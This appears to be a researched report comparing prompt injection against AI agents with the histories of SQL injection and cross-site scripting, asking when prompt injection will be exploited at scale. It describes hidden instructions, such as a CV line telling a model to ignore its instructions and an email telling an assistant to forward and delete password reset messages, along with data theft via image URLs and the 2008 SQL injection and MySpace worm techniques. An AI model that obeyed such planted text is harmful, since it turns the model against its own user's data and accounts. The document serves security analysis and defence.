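# When Known Weaknesses in AI Agents Will Be Exploited at Scale

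## What the question asks and how AI agents are attacked

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so that it can browse, run code, send messages or spend money on a user's behalf. Agents tend to obey instructions that someone has planted in the material they read, a weakness researchers have discussed publicly since 2022. Many people have shown that this kind of attack works, but when criminals will use it against large numbers of victims at once is still an open question. Older kinds of software weakness offer some guidance. Several were eventually exploited at scale, and the dates of the first warning and the mass exploitation can be looked up. Others never reached that stage. Comparing them with AI agents requires knowing how the attack works and which dates to look for in each case.

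### How a text can turn an agent against its user

A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2025) describes an agent as software that runs such a model in a loop. The software prompts the model, reads the output, runs whatever tool the output calls for and puts the result into the next prompt. Chu (2026), in *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents*, adds that agents keep a memory between sessions and carry out multi-step plans, with tools such as web browsers, file systems and payment services. Much of what the tools return is text that the user did not write and has never seen.

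David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiting system in *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, an article from December 2025. The recruiter's software instructs a model to score whether a CV meets the requirements of the job, then adds each candidate's CV to the prompt. One candidate has hidden a sentence in the CV telling the model to ignore its previous instructions and approve the CV for interview. A person reading the page wouldn't notice the sentence, but the model receives it and the recruiter's instruction as one continuous text, and may well act on the hidden sentence. The candidate only needed to be able to submit a CV, with no password or access to the recruiter's computers.

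This happens because a model predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from all the tokens before it, and nothing in that process marks some as commands and the rest as material to work on. Developers can label the untrusted parts or train a model to prioritize its operator's instructions. Both lower the odds of a successful attack, but David C doubts that anyone will ever remove the problem completely.

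In the recruiter's case the damage is a wasted interview, but the damage grows with the agent's permissions. Security engineers have long used the term "confused deputy" for a program with high privileges that is misused by someone with lower privileges. An agent that reads a stranger's text while logged in as its user closely fits that description. David C draws from this the practical rule that the worst outcome of an attack is whatever the attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

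The software developer Simon Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three conditions that together are enough for an attacker to steal data through an agent: the agent can reach private data, it reads content that an attacker can influence, and it can send information out. Removing any one of them prevents the theft. An assistant that reads and sends email meets all three by design. Willison imagines a message that asks such an assistant to forward the user's password reset emails to another address and then delete them from the inbox. Data can also leave through a tool that loads images from the web, because the image's address can contain the data. The three conditions cover only theft, and an agent with permission to delete files or make payments can do serious damage without sending data to anyone.

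None of these attacks works every time. Models respond differently to the same text on different runs, so a planted instruction that fails against one agent may succeed against the next.

### Direct and indirect prompt injection

Prompt injection is the general name for an attack that uses text to make a language model follow an attacker's instructions instead of those of its developer or user. NIST classifies it by who the attacker is. In direct prompt injection, the attacker is the system's user, who types instructions that override the developer's. In indirect prompt injection, a third party plants the instructions in something the model will read, such as a web page, an email or a code repository, and the victim is often the user.

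The direct form became widely known first. On 11 September 2022 Riley Goodside published examples using GPT-3, at the time a leading language model from OpenAI. Goodside asked it to translate an English text into French, but the text said to ignore the directions above and produce a taunt instead. GPT-3 produced the taunt. A day later Willison (2022), in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, named the attack "prompt injection" by analogy with SQL injection, an older attack in which text typed into a web form runs as a database command. Willison (2025) has since credited the phrase to a tweet of 13 May 2022, but it caught on in September, and that is the date that matters for what a would-be attacker could have known.

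Prompt injection is easy to confuse with jailbreaking, in which a user persuades a model to break its maker's rules, for instance by giving out a recipe for napalm. Willison complains that developers who confuse the two dismiss prompt injection as something that would only embarrass someone else. A jailbreak usually doesn't put a third party's data or money at risk.

The indirect form dates from February 2023, when *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) described and demonstrated it. The targets included Microsoft's Bing Chat, which then ran on GPT-4, and test applications that the researchers had built. Bing Chat could read the page open in the user's browser from a sidebar, and instructions on that page steered it even when the user could not see them. Attackers could also deliver such text through, for example, web pages pushed up the search rankings, emails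 that an assistant processes as they arrive, or public code that a programming assistant consults. A short instruction, which is harder to notice, could tell the model to fetch a longer one from elsewhere. The paper also described how an email might tell an assistant to forward it to other people, so that the instruction would spread like a computer worm.

Indirect injection matters far more for exploitation at scale. An attacker using direct injection has to converse with each system, and the target is usually the company that runs it. An indirect injection on a popular web page can affect every susceptible agent that reads the page. In early 2023, Greshake and colleagues wrote of "potentially affecting millions of benign users", but they were describing the attack's possible reach and had attacked no real users.

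### A class of weakness and a single bug

The histories relevant to AI agents are those of vulnerability classes, which are kinds of weakness that recur across many products. Most software security news is about single bugs, each a mistake in one product that its maker then repairs. MITRE, an American non-profit corporation, keeps a public list of vulnerability classes called the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). MITRE's *Frequently Asked Questions (FAQ)* uses "weakness" for the class and "vulnerability" for one instance of it in one product. The standard beginner's example, given in MITRE's *New to CWE*, is a password written into a product's code, where the owner cannot change it. Many manufacturers have made that mistake independently, and when one corrects it, the others' products are no safer.

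Prompt injection has had its own entry in MITRE's list of software weaknesses since November 2024, more than two years after it got its name. The entry, *CWE-1427*, gives examples from four unrelated products: a framework for building applications on language models, an email analysis service, a library that writes database queries and a business dashboard. By August 2026, the vulnerability registry behind GCVE's *Improper Neutralization of Input Used for LLM Prompting* had 19 numbered bugs under this heading. One was in a set of agent tools from Amazon, where an injection could bypass the step that asks for consent before the agent runs a system command.

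A class of vulnerabilities can remain open for many years after individual bugs in it are fixed. In June 2025, Willison listed fourteen products found vulnerable to data theft through prompt injection between April 2023 and February 2025, beginning with ChatGPT, and three more from the preceding weeks. The vendors fixed nearly all of them promptly, usually by closing the route by which the data left, but this does not stop the model from following planted text. For AI agents, the relevant measure is therefore how long a whole class stays known and open before somebody exploits it widely, rather than the time from the disclosure of a single bug to its first malicious use, which security companies often report.

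MITRE warns that indirect injection may have a different root cause from direct injection, namely that the developer built prompts from untrusted outside sources. If so, the two forms are separate classes with separate starting dates, and the date for agents is February 2023. If they are a single class, the date is September 2022. The five-month difference matters little for lags measured in years, and the later date fits better because the indirect form threatens an agent's users.

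### Four milestones

Each class, old or new, has up to four dates that are worth establishing:

- **First written warning.** The earliest public text that describes the weakness as a danger.
- **First public working demonstration.** Somebody shows the attack succeeding, in enough detail for others to repeat it.
- **First malicious use.** The earliest known use against people who had not agreed to a test, to the attacker's gain or the victim's loss.
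- **Exploitation at scale.** One method compromises thousands or more unrelated victims within months.

The lag, unless another starting point is named, runs from the demonstration to exploitation at scale.

Even for a class as recent as direct prompt injection, the dates depend heavily on how the milestones are defined. The security company Preamble reported the problem privately to OpenAI on 3 May 2022, four months before Goodside's examples, and released the correspondence on 22 September, according to its *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022). Selvi (2022), in *Exploring Prompt Injection Attacks*, gives the same order of events. Preamble has a fair claim to have found the problem first, but its private email informed only OpenAI, so neither criminals nor other developers could act on it. The milestones therefore use public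 dates. This rule also works for the 1990s, when private reports left few traces.

The tweet of 13 May 2022 was public, but its writer only asked whether something like SQL injection might be possible against services built on GPT-3. That could be a warning or a good guess. Warnings are often hard to separate from speculation, which is the main reason for measuring time from the demonstration, since anyone who reads it has a method that works.

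The third milestone also has a case that is hard to classify. On 15 September 2022, four days after Goodside's post, Twitter users took over a bot that a recruitment startup, remoteli.io, had connected to GPT-3 to reply to posts about remote work. They got it to repeat nonsense, reveal its original instructions and, in an example that Willison preserved, threaten to overthrow the president. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 352* records the episode as a hijacking. It happened in the wild, meaning outside research and on a system that researchers had not set up. It is harder to say whether it was malicious, because the startup had not agreed to it but the users seem to have been after jokes. Pranks on a public bot are weak evidence about when theft will begin, and a date based on one needs a note saying so.

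### What counts as scale

The threshold for the fourth milestone is a convention, and each part of it excludes something. "One method" rules out adding up many separate break-ins, each planned by hand. "Unrelated" victims are separate people or organisations whose own machine, account or agent the attacker has taken over. Ten thousand computers inside one company count as one victim, as does a retailer that loses a million customer records from a single database. "Within months" is needed because attackers will use almost any weakness against some thousands of victims over decades. The number is set in the thousands because that is roughly where attackers must have stopped choosing victims by name and begun attacking whoever is exposed. Setting it at five hundred or fifty thousand would move some borderline cases but would not turn a hand-run intrusion into a mass attack.

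The threshold also counts only compromises, not attempts. If a million agents read a page with a planted instruction and ignore it, there are no victims. Counts of pages with planted instructions on the public web therefore measure how hard attackers are trying.

The number of agents attacked indicates little about the harm done. One injected instruction that reaches an agent with authority over a company's payments, or over software that many other firms install, could do more harm than emptying several thousand mailboxes. By David C's rule, the loss depends on what the agent can do. An organisation whose agents have such permissions has reason to worry well before any mass attack, and the date of the fourth milestone is not the most important one for it.

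The question excludes two related subjects. The first is attackers' use of AI as a tool, such as for writing malware or phishing emails, which Chu also leaves to a separate literature. In those cases the AI system works as its operator intends, and the victims may have no agent at all. The question does include cases where a criminal uses a language model to write the hidden text that hijacks someone else's agent, because the attack exploits that agent. The second excluded subject is harm that an agent does without an attacker, such as misreading a request and deleting the wrong files. These accidents may turn out to be more common than attacks, but they do not depend on when criminals take an interest, and the history of earlier vulnerability classes has no bearing on their timing.

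## SQL injection, described in 1998 and mass-exploited from 2008

Willison named prompt injection after SQL injection. A hacker magazine described SQL injection at the end of 1998, along with the remedy that developers still use. Over the next nine years, criminals used it to rob companies one at a time. In the first days of 2008, an automated attack used it to alter tens of thousands of websites.

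### How typed text becomes a database command

Most websites with changing content keep it in a database. The site's software fetches what it needs by sending commands in Structured Query Language (SQL), and it often builds those commands from text that a visitor has typed. A login form is the usual textbook case, as in Cert-IST's *The SQL injection attacks of recent months* (2008), an article by a French incident response team. If a user called Martin logs in with the password "sesame", the site sends the database this command:

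`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Martin' AND password = 'sesame'`

The database returns Martin's record only if both parts match. The quotation marks tell it where each piece of typed text begins and ends. An attacker who types `Martin' --` as the name and leaves the password empty changes the command itself:

`SELECT * FROM users WHERE name = 'Martin' --' AND password = ''`

The attacker's quotation mark closes the name early, and the two hyphens make the database ignore the rest of the line, including the password check. The site then logs the attacker in as Martin. Other inputs can read or alter other tables and, on some databases, run programs on the server.

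Developers can partly prevent the attack by doubling every quotation mark a visitor types, which makes the database treat it as an ordinary character. This doesn't work where the site expects a number, because numbers in SQL have no quotation marks around them. An attacker can add commands after the number without typing a quotation mark.

A parameterised query closes both gaps. The software sends the command with a placeholder for the input, such as `WHERE name = ?`, and sends the typed text separately. The database interprets the command before it reads the text, so it searches for a user literally named `Martin' --` and finds nobody. A placeholder can only stand for a value, so a site that lets a visitor's input choose which table to read must still check that input itself. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK NCSC Raises Alarms Over Prompt Injection Attacks*, David C groups SQL injection with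 cross-site scripting and buffer overflows as flaws in which a system executes data as an instruction. A language model, however, has no separate channel for the data.

### The first description and the first live target

*NT Web Technology Vulnerabilities* (rain.forest.puppy, 1998) gave the first public description of SQL injection. This pseudonymous survey of holes in Microsoft's web software appeared on 25 December 1998 in Phrack, an online magazine for hackers. It explains that Microsoft SQL Server 6.5 would run two commands placed one after the other, so a visitor could "piggyback" a command on the site's own. It uses a telephone directory as an example, which includes the trick with numbers. A colleague had already told Microsoft, which, by the author's account, answered that this was not a problem.

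The article ends its advice with the best protection, passing the visitor's input to the database as parameters. The remedy was therefore public on the same day as the attack. Nine years later, *Mass SQL Injection Attacks Infect Thousands of Websites* (2008) still urged developers to adopt it.

In February 2000, a little over a year after the Phrack article, the same author published *How I hacked PacketStorm*, about an attack on a security website with a discussion forum. Changing one word in the address of a forum page produced an error message that printed the SQL command behind the page. The author then downloaded a trial copy of the forum software, searched its code for an unprotected input, and found one in the number that set a user's preferred sort order for posts. Adding two more settings after that number turned an ordinary account into an administrator's, which gave access to about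 800 scrambled passwords. The attack still took some guesswork because PacketStorm ran the paid version of the software, which had slightly different column names.

The write-up included two scripts for repeating the attack on other forums running the same software. Its author reported taking only two passwords, for testing, and thanked PacketStorm for being a good sport, so the attack was closer to a demonstration than to malicious use.

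Either text could count as the first public working demonstration. The Phrack article is the better choice because it gave usable commands that its author had tried on a real database product. A stricter standard, requiring a successful attack on a live website, would move the date to February 2000 and shorten the lag by thirteen months.

### Thefts from one company at a time

In an early case that drew official attention, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged the clothing company Guess with having left its website open to SQL injection since at least October 2000. In February 2002 a visitor used the flaw to read customers' credit card numbers. Stephen Cobb, writing for a retail trade publication about what is evidently the same incident, put the number of exposed customers at about 200,000. Netcraft's *US regulators probe security lapses at retailers* identifies the visitor as Jeremiah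 Jacks, a programmer, who found a similar hole at the pet supplies chain PetCo with the help of a Google search for suitable pages on its site. The Guess case often appears in lists of early SQL injection breaches, but it involved no known thief and establishes only that the card numbers were accessible.

In September 2004, a hacker used SQL injection to break in through the website of CardSystems Solutions, which authorised card payments for about 119,000 merchants and kept the data from customers' magnetic stripes for up to thirty days. The FTC's *In the Matter of CardSystems Solutions, Inc* (2006) describes the attack, in which the hacker installed programs that, from November, sent the stored data out every four days. The hacker obtained the details of tens of millions of cards, and early in 2005 banks began to find several million dollars of purchases made with counterfeit cards. The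 FTC faulted the company for not using simple, cheap and readily available defences against SQL injection. Criminals may well have used the method before 2004, since a company had little reason to announce a theft that no one else had noticed.

The largest of these thefts came just before the mass attacks. According to the indictment, *United States of America v. Albert Gonzalez* (US Department of Justice, 2009), Gonzalez and two hackers in or near Russia broke into the payment processor Heartland on 26 December 2007 and took more than 130 million card numbers. The same group had used SQL injection against 7-Eleven that August and against a company related to the Hannaford supermarkets in November, when it took another 4.2 million card numbers. Heartland stated in its annual report, as quoted in GuruFocus' *Heartland Payment Systems Inc. Reports Operating Results (10-K)*, that the intrusion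 had cost it $146.1 million by the end of 2010, before it recovered $31.2 million from insurers. About $115 million of that cost went on settling claims.

The group prepared these break-ins by hand. Gonzalez and an accomplice went through a list of the Fortune 500 companies, then visited shops to see what kind of checkout terminals they used. They tested their malicious software against about twenty antivirus programs. Under the definition of scale used here, Heartland counts as one victim, regardless of how many cards it lost. A method that requires visiting shops does not reach thousands of companies in a few months.

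### The automated attacks of 2008

In November 2007 the SANS Internet Storm Center, which collects reports of attacks, received a log of a different kind of attack. *Mass exploits with SQL Injection* (Zdrnja, 2008) matched it to an attack that was spreading in the first week of January 2008, apparently from an improved version of the same program. The January attack hit websites that had little in common apart from the flaw. SC Magazine (2008) reported that at one point it had compromised more than 70,000 sites, including university and government sites.

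How the attackers managed this became clear in April, when the Center obtained one of their tools, with an interface in Chinese. Zdrnja (2008), in *The 10.000 web sites infection mystery solved*, describes how it worked:

1. The operator entered the piece of web code to plant, by default a link to a script on the attackers' own server.
2. The tool contacted a payment page on a site in China. Zdrnja guessed that somebody was paying the attackers for their work.
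3. It searched Google for web addresses of a form typical of pages that Microsoft's web software builds on request, often from a database.
4. It sent an SQL command to the sites it found, and where a site was vulnerable the command added the link to the text stored in its database.

The same command worked on every site because SQL Server keeps a catalogue of its own tables and columns. The injected command read the catalogue, went through all the columns that held text and appended the link to each entry. The PacketStorm intruder had needed the source code and some luck to learn the names of a few columns, but the 2008 attackers didn't need to know anything about a site. To get past simple filters, they also encoded the command as a long string of digits and letters, which the database turned back into SQL.

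Once the link was in the database, the site served it to everyone who opened a page. Visitors' browsers fetched the attackers' script, which tried a series of known flaws in the browser and its add-ons. The flaws used in January included one that Microsoft had patched in April 2006. If any attempt worked, the visitor's computer silently installed a program that recorded keystrokes or, in the April attacks, one aimed at players of online games. Patrik (2008) stresses in *Mass SQL Injection*, a post for the security company F-Secure, that the attackers used no bug in Microsoft's web server or database. They relied on a mistake that thousands of developers had separately made in their own code.

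In May, a second group took up the method using Asprox, a botnet (a network of hijacked computers under one operator) that had until then sent fraudulent emails. On 12 May, Stewart (2008), in *Danmec/Asprox SQL Injection Attack Tool Analysis*, observed the botnet sending its machines a new program disguised as a Microsoft security component. The program searched Google for pages of the same type and injected a hidden frame into the sites it could alter. The frame sent visitors to a server that Stewart thought probably infected their computers with the botnet's software. The injection tool did not spread by itself, but each newly infected computer could then be used to attack more sites.

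Asprox joined the wave after its early months, though some accounts have credited it with the whole wave. The Register's *Botnet sics zombie soldiers on gimpy websites* reported that it had about 15,000 machines before the change and had infected only about 1,000 pages when the article appeared. SC Media's *Asprox botnet launches new wave of SQL injection* later put the May total at more than 2,000 websites. Stewart thought its operators were probably in Eastern Europe, whereas the earlier attacks seemed to come from China. So two apparently separate groups were using nearly the same technique within six months of the first log.

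### What the counts measure

Very large counts of the attacks soon appeared, but they measured different things. On 24 April 2008 F-Secure's Google search for the planted link returned more than 510,000 pages. The Register's search returned 173,000, and a contributor to the SANS Internet Storm Center who repeated that search got 226,000. The contributor warned that these were not all separate websites and that the attackers had hit many sites more than once. One database owner found the link back in the database every other day.

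The company Breach Security reported that half a million websites were hit in the whole of 2008, according to Dark Reading's *More Than 500,000 Websites Hit By New Form Of SQL Injection*. This figure deserves some caution because it is close to F-Secure's count of pages in April, and one site can have thousands of pages. Folkerts (2009), in *Incident Handlers Guide to SQL Injection Worms*, complained of "grossly exaggerated accounts" in the news but accepted that the attackers had compromised hundreds of thousands of sites at the peak.

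*Website-infecting SQL injection attacks hit 450,000 a day* (Acohido, 2009) reports that IBM helped large corporations block about 5,000 attempted SQL injections a day in the first five months of 2008, 25,000 a day by mid-June, and over 450,000 a day by October. Tom Cross, who managed IBM's X-Force research team, told eWeek in December 2009 that the daily figure had reached 600,000 that summer.

IBM's figures count attempts detected on the networks of clients who paid it for monitoring. A blocked attempt has no victim, and one website can receive thousands of attempts. The total also depends on how many clients IBM has and what its software recognises, and it excludes smaller organisations, which were less likely to pay for such protection. Even so, new clients alone cannot explain the rise from 5,000 to 450,000, which fits other companies' reports of more attackers and more automation.

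Anyone relying only on the same figures would have dated the start of the mass attacks about five months late. IBM's count stayed at about 5,000 a day from January to May, despite the January attack on 70,000 sites and a much larger one in April. Acohido's article dates the start of the automation to June 2008, when IBM's numbers jumped, while Acohido's *FAQ* (2009) dates it to the spring. The log from November 2007 is earlier than either date.

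January 2008 is the best date for the start of exploitation at scale. Even if the count of 70,000 sites was ten times too high, attackers using one method had altered the databases of several thousand unrelated owners within weeks. The lag is nine years and about two weeks from the Phrack article, or just under eight years from the PacketStorm write-up.

### Why it took nine years

The technical means were available from the beginning. The Phrack article suggests commands to add to a site's own, including one that reads `sysobjects`, part of the catalogue that the 2008 tool searched for tables to alter. Jacks used Google to look for promising pages at PetCo years before the tool automated such searches. An able programmer could probably have combined these techniques by the early 2000s.

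One reason nobody mass-exploited SQL injection before 2008 is that attackers wanted the data in the database. That data differs from site to site, so somebody had to find the valuable table, work out what was in it and get it out unnoticed. Ryan Barnett, a researcher at Breach Security, told Dark Reading that SQL injection used to need manual reconnaissance, which the new script reduced to a single request. The script could do this only because the attackers no longer cared what the database contained and were adding the same link everywhere.

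Attackers were now after the computers of the people who visited the site. Only some sites store card numbers, but almost all have visitors, and a program that records a visitor's keystrokes can collect their passwords for all the other sites they use. IBM's *X-Force 2008 Trend & Risk Report* (2009) notes that full control of a user's computer is valuable however unimportant the website that led to it. So many more sites were now worth attacking that it made sense to automate the search for them.

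By 2008 criminals also had a business that could use the traffic. They ran exploit kits, ready-made software that identifies a visitor's browser and picks an attack to match. Cross told eWeek that the people who ran these kits needed visitors, and that SQL injection let them take visitors from legitimate sites. Uri Rivner, commenting under Acohido's FAQ, wrote that programs for stealing passwords had become cheap and easy to use over the previous couple of years, but that the fraudsters using them lacked a way to reach huge numbers of victims.

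IBM's report explains this in terms of costs and revenue. A criminal's revenue depends on how many vulnerable machines there are and what each is worth, and the costs include the work of turning access into money. Criminals quickly exploit weaknesses that fit an existing routine. Microsoft announced a flaw in its Snapshot Viewer, a browser component, on 7 July 2008, and the exploit kits included it three days later. SQL injection didn't fit a mass-market routine until somebody saw that it could be used to send visitors to the kits.

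This account comes from security companies looking back, and nobody can test it by seeing what would have happened without exploit kits. The growing number of exposed websites probably mattered too. F-Secure wrote in its post that more and more websites were running on databases, though it gave no figures, and a mass attack in 2000 would have found fewer of them. But the choice of target explains why the attacks went from single companies to tens of thousands of sites within a few weeks, which growth in numbers does not.

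### Is the flaw rare now?

Disclosures of new SQL injection flaws more than doubled in 2008, then fell in the first half of 2009. Cross took the fall as a sign that organisations were taking the problem seriously. But similar waves of attacks came every summer from 2008 to 2010, according to Dark Reading's *IBM Cites Three Consecutive Summers Of SQL Injection Attacks*, and Cross thought the same group might be behind all three. In 2011 another attack, Lizamoon, planted links at about 500,000 web addresses, by the security company Websense's count. Cisco thought defenders had shut it down before it did much damage.

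Repairs were slow because the flaw was spread across so much separate code. IBM found that 74 per cent of all web application flaws disclosed in 2008, not just SQL injection, had no patch by the end of the year. That figure excludes software that companies had written for their own sites, which often nobody had checked for the flaw and which had no vendor to fix it.

SQL injection is still not rare in new bug reports, although a complete remedy has been available since 1998. Common tools for building websites use parameterised queries by default, so a developer today has to bypass the default to make the old mistake. Yet SQL injection came third in 2024 and second in 2025 in MITRE's yearly list of the most dangerous software weaknesses, which ranks them by how often they appear among newly recorded bugs and how severe those bugs are. The list includes bugs in obscure products with few users,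 so it doesn't show what share of websites has the flaw.

A single SQL injection bug can still do great harm. In late May 2023 the extortion group Cl0p began exploiting a previously unknown one in MOVEit Transfer, Progress Software's file-exchange product. Cl0p stole data from the servers before Progress had released a patch, and threatened to publish it. Counts of the affected organisations later passed 2,000. Many of those had never run MOVEit and lost their data through a supplier that did, such as a payroll company, so the number whose own servers Cl0p broke into is smaller and may fall short of the thousands needed to count as exploitation at scale. Like the thieves at CardSystems, Cl0p wanted stored data. It could steal from so many organisations at once because they or their suppliers had all installed the same product, which held valuable files almost everywhere it ran.

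## Cross-site scripting, from the 2000 advisory to the MySpace worm

Cross-site scripting is a mistake similar to SQL injection, except that a visitor's text runs as a program in other visitors' browsers. Security specialists described it as a class of weakness in February 2000. Five years and eight months later, a teenager used it to alter over a million profiles on the social network MySpace in less than a day, more or less as a joke. Criminals have had much less success with it on that scale, although experts warned after the MySpace worm that worse would follow.

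### How a visitor's text becomes a script

A web page reaches the browser as text, with tags in angle brackets that control how the browser treats what follows. One of these tags marks a script, a small program that the browser runs when it loads the page. If a site puts text typed by a visitor into a page, and that text includes a tagged script, the browser runs the script as if the site's developers had written it.

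Browsers normally let a script read only material from the site it came from, so a script on one site can't read a user's mail on another. An injected script arrives in a page from the trusted site, so the browser gives it that site's privileges. It can read anything on the page and often the cookie, the data the site uses to recognise a logged-in user. Anyone who copies the cookie may be able to use the account without a password. The script can also act on the site in the user's name.

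In the reflected form, the site sends the text back only to the person who submitted it. A typical case is a search page that repeats the search term above the results. The attacker creates a link to that page with a script in place of the search term, and has to persuade the victim to click on it. In the stored form, the site keeps the text and shows it to other people. The attacker might post a message containing a script on a discussion board, and the script runs for everyone who opens the message. Indirect prompt injection resembles the stored form.

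The basic remedy is to encode visitors' text, replacing each angle bracket with a code that the browser displays as a bracket but does not treat as the start of a tag. This doesn't work for a site that wants to let users add some tags, such as those for colours and pictures. Such a site has to filter out the dangerous tags and let the rest through, which is much harder. *Malicious Yahooligans* (Chien, 2006) describes how Yahoo Mail's filter deleted one forbidden item from a tag but did not check what was left, so an attacker could hide a second forbidden item where it had no effect until the filter deleted the first.

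### The advisory and the argument on Bugtraq

The CERT Coordination Center, a security response centre at Carnegie Mellon University, published advisory CA-2000-02 jointly with four US government bodies on 2 February 2000. The advisory covers both forms but treats the stored one as familiar, since discussion sites had "long guarded" against it. Many sites had overlooked the reflected form because visitors seemed to have no reason to send malicious code that only they would see. Although CERT had received no reports of malicious use, it warned that attackers could read what people typed into forms, alter cookies so that the attack continued on later visits, and reach servers inside a company through an employee's browser.

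Engineers at Microsoft had been researching the problem since December 1999. According to Microsoft's *Happy 10th birthday Cross-Site Scripting!* (2009), they chose the name in January 2000 from a list that also included "Fraudulent Scripting". Microsoft's *Cross-Site Scripting Security Exposure Executive Summary* (2000), published the same day as the advisory, called it a new class of attack and named e-commerce sites as the most likely targets. No tool could repair it automatically, so each site's programmers would have to go through their pages by hand.

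The advisory met some doubt on Bugtraq, a mailing list where specialists published and discussed security flaws. Shockro, the subscriber who forwarded it, asked whether the problem was more than an annoyance. Slemko (2000), a member of the Apache Software Foundation whom CERT had thanked for help with the advisory, answered that most of the top commerce sites were vulnerable to some degree. Patches from software vendors would not be enough, because every site also had to fix the pages it had written itself. Hollebeek (2000), in *recent 'cross site scripting' CERT advisory*, corrected press reports of a single new bug, explaining that this was a whole class of attacks and that hackers had already used it against Hotmail and eBay.

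Attacks on both sites had been demonstrated publicly. On 24 August 1998, Cervenka (1998), in *Serious Security Hole in Hotmail*, announced an email that made Hotmail users log in again as soon as they opened it and sent their passwords to the attacker. The following spring, the website that hosted this demonstration added one for eBay, in which a script in an auction listing stole bidders' passwords. Packet Storm's *The eBayla Bug and How to Protect Yourself* (1999) preserves the description, including a remark that the script could be changed into a virus that copied itself into the victim's own auctions. eBay acknowledged that the attack worked, but its spokesman told Festa (1999) of CNET News that "you have to put it all in perspective", because sellers used scripts to describe their goods.

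Slemko objected that Hollebeek's examples missed the point of the advisory. In a second post, Slemko (2000) said that the stored form was old and largely dealt with, but that the reflected form affected far more sites and hardly anyone had understood it. Slemko expected a flood of exploits once "nasty people" caught on, but the first attack at scale used the stored form.

### The Samy worm

A 19-year-old in Los Angeles, who used the name Samy, released the worm on MySpace just after midnight on 4 October 2005. MySpace let members decorate their profiles with tags and tried to filter out scripts, but Samy found ways around the filter. When a logged-in member opened Samy's profile, a script ran in that member's browser. It did the following:

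1. It sent Samy a friend request from the viewer's account.
2. It added the words "but most of all, samy is my hero" to the viewer's profile.
3. It copied itself into that profile, where it ran again for the next person who looked.

Computerworld New Zealand's *Teen uses worm to boost popularity* (2005) gives Samy's account of the spread. He had 200 friend requests after eight hours. After thirteen hours he had more than 2,500 new friends and another 6,400 requests, which implies the total doubled about every 55 minutes. At that rate it would pass a million about six hours later. Samy recalled seeing 200,000, going out for a burrito and coming home to find a million. MySpace had 32 million members at the time, so the worm had altered about 3 per cent of profiles. The company had to take the site offline to remove it.

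Jeremiah Grossman, founder of the website security company WhiteHat Security, compared the worm with earlier ones that attacked computers directly. His paper *Cross-Site Scripting Worms & Viruses* (2007) reports that Code Red infected 359,000 machines in its first day in 2001 and Blaster 336,000 in 2003. These worms tried internet addresses at random, so most of their attempts failed, while every member who opened an infected MySpace profile was a potential victim. The comparison makes Samy's worm look somewhat more serious than it was, because Code Red and Blaster took over computers and Samy's script acted only in the browser.

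The worm did little damage, but it still counts as exploitation at scale, because the definition sets no condition about motive.

### Why it happened in 2005

In 2000 few websites gave a self-copying script a way to spread. Customers of an online shop write very little that other customers read. A script on eBay could have spread only through bidders who were also selling something. On MySpace every member had a page, and members spent much of their time looking at one another's pages while logged in. The site served 9.5 billion page views in September 2005.

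Scripts had also become better at sending requests. To alter a profile, Samy's script had to fetch pages from MySpace, find a hidden code in the site's forms and send the forms back with that code. It used XMLHttpRequest, a browser function that lets a script send requests and read the replies in the background. By 2005 developers were using this function widely, including in Google Maps, and in February of that year the technique was named AJAX. Chien, writing about the later Yahoo worm, explains that without this technique each request would have loaded a new page, which would have stopped the script and might have alerted the user.

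Older methods might have been enough for a clumsier worm. CERT noted in 2000 that an injected script could post data to other pages of the same site, and the eBay demonstration sent passwords through a self-submitting form. The growth of social networks therefore probably mattered more than the new function, since no earlier technique could have spread a worm without enough pages to infect.

Some people had expected such a worm. Katrin (2006) noted in *Yamanner*, a post for the security company F-Secure, that the idea of a worm spreading through webmail dated back to at least 2001. Alcorn (2005) described self-spreading scripts as a new threat in *The Cross-site Scripting Virus*, a paper last edited on 28 September 2005, six days before Samy's release.

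### WhiteHat's forecast

Grossman's paper predicted that more of these worms would appear, spread faster and do more damage. People who wrote earlier malicious software had first learned how to make it spread and added harmful functions later, so Samy's prank looked like the experimental stage. Grossman thought that such worms could send spam, defraud customers or direct huge numbers of browsers at one target. A million browsers with an average connection of 128 kilobits per second could together send about 122 gigabits per second, while the attacks that knocked out Yahoo, Amazon and other large sites in 2000 had reportedly exceeded one gigabit per second. In the worst case, an attacker would compromise a script that an advertising company supplied to many websites and infect millions of people at once.

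WhiteHat sold tests for this flaw, and the paper ends with an advertisement for them. But the paper was right about how many such flaws there were. In July 2006, *Alert("Your new friend is a worm")* (SGMasood, 2006) described a quick check by F-Secure of two social networks with a reported 80 million users between them. Within half an hour, the company had found more than six flaws in each that a worm might be able to use.

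### What followed

More worms appeared, including one that began spreading through Yahoo Mail on 11 June 2006 and was activated by opening a message. Chien used a visitor counter on the worm author's website to estimate that it infected close to 200,000 users in two days. Redmond Channel Partner's *Yahoo Says E-Mail Worm Contained* (2006) reported Yahoo's statement that the worm affected "a very small fraction" of its more than 200 million accounts, and 200,000 would be 0.1 per cent. The worm collected email addresses, which a spammer could have used, and may have earned its author some advertising income. But the author also wrote to antivirus companies to ask for a job.

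In December 2007 a worm on Google's social network Orkut infected almost 400,000 accounts according to *Worm on Google's Orkut* (Mikko, 2007), or more than 650,000 according to *Worm Squirms Through Google's Orkut* (eWeek, 2007). It apparently did not try to steal personal data, and its author meant it as a warning, according to a report quoted by CGISecurity (2007). *Google-owned social network sees 400,000 users hit by XSS attack* (iTnews) describes another attack on Orkut, which silently added its victims to a community for the infected.

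In September 2010, a script in a tweet ran as soon as a Twitter user moved the mouse over it. The company had fixed the flaw a month earlier but accidentally reopened it in an update, according to Twitter's *all about onmouseover incident*. In an article copied on Vulners, a researcher named Raiu estimated that over 500,000 were infected. Magnus Holm, who wrote the worm, said it was not meant to do any real harm, according to eWeek's *Twitter Says Security Flaw Patched*, but other people used the same flaw for their own purposes.

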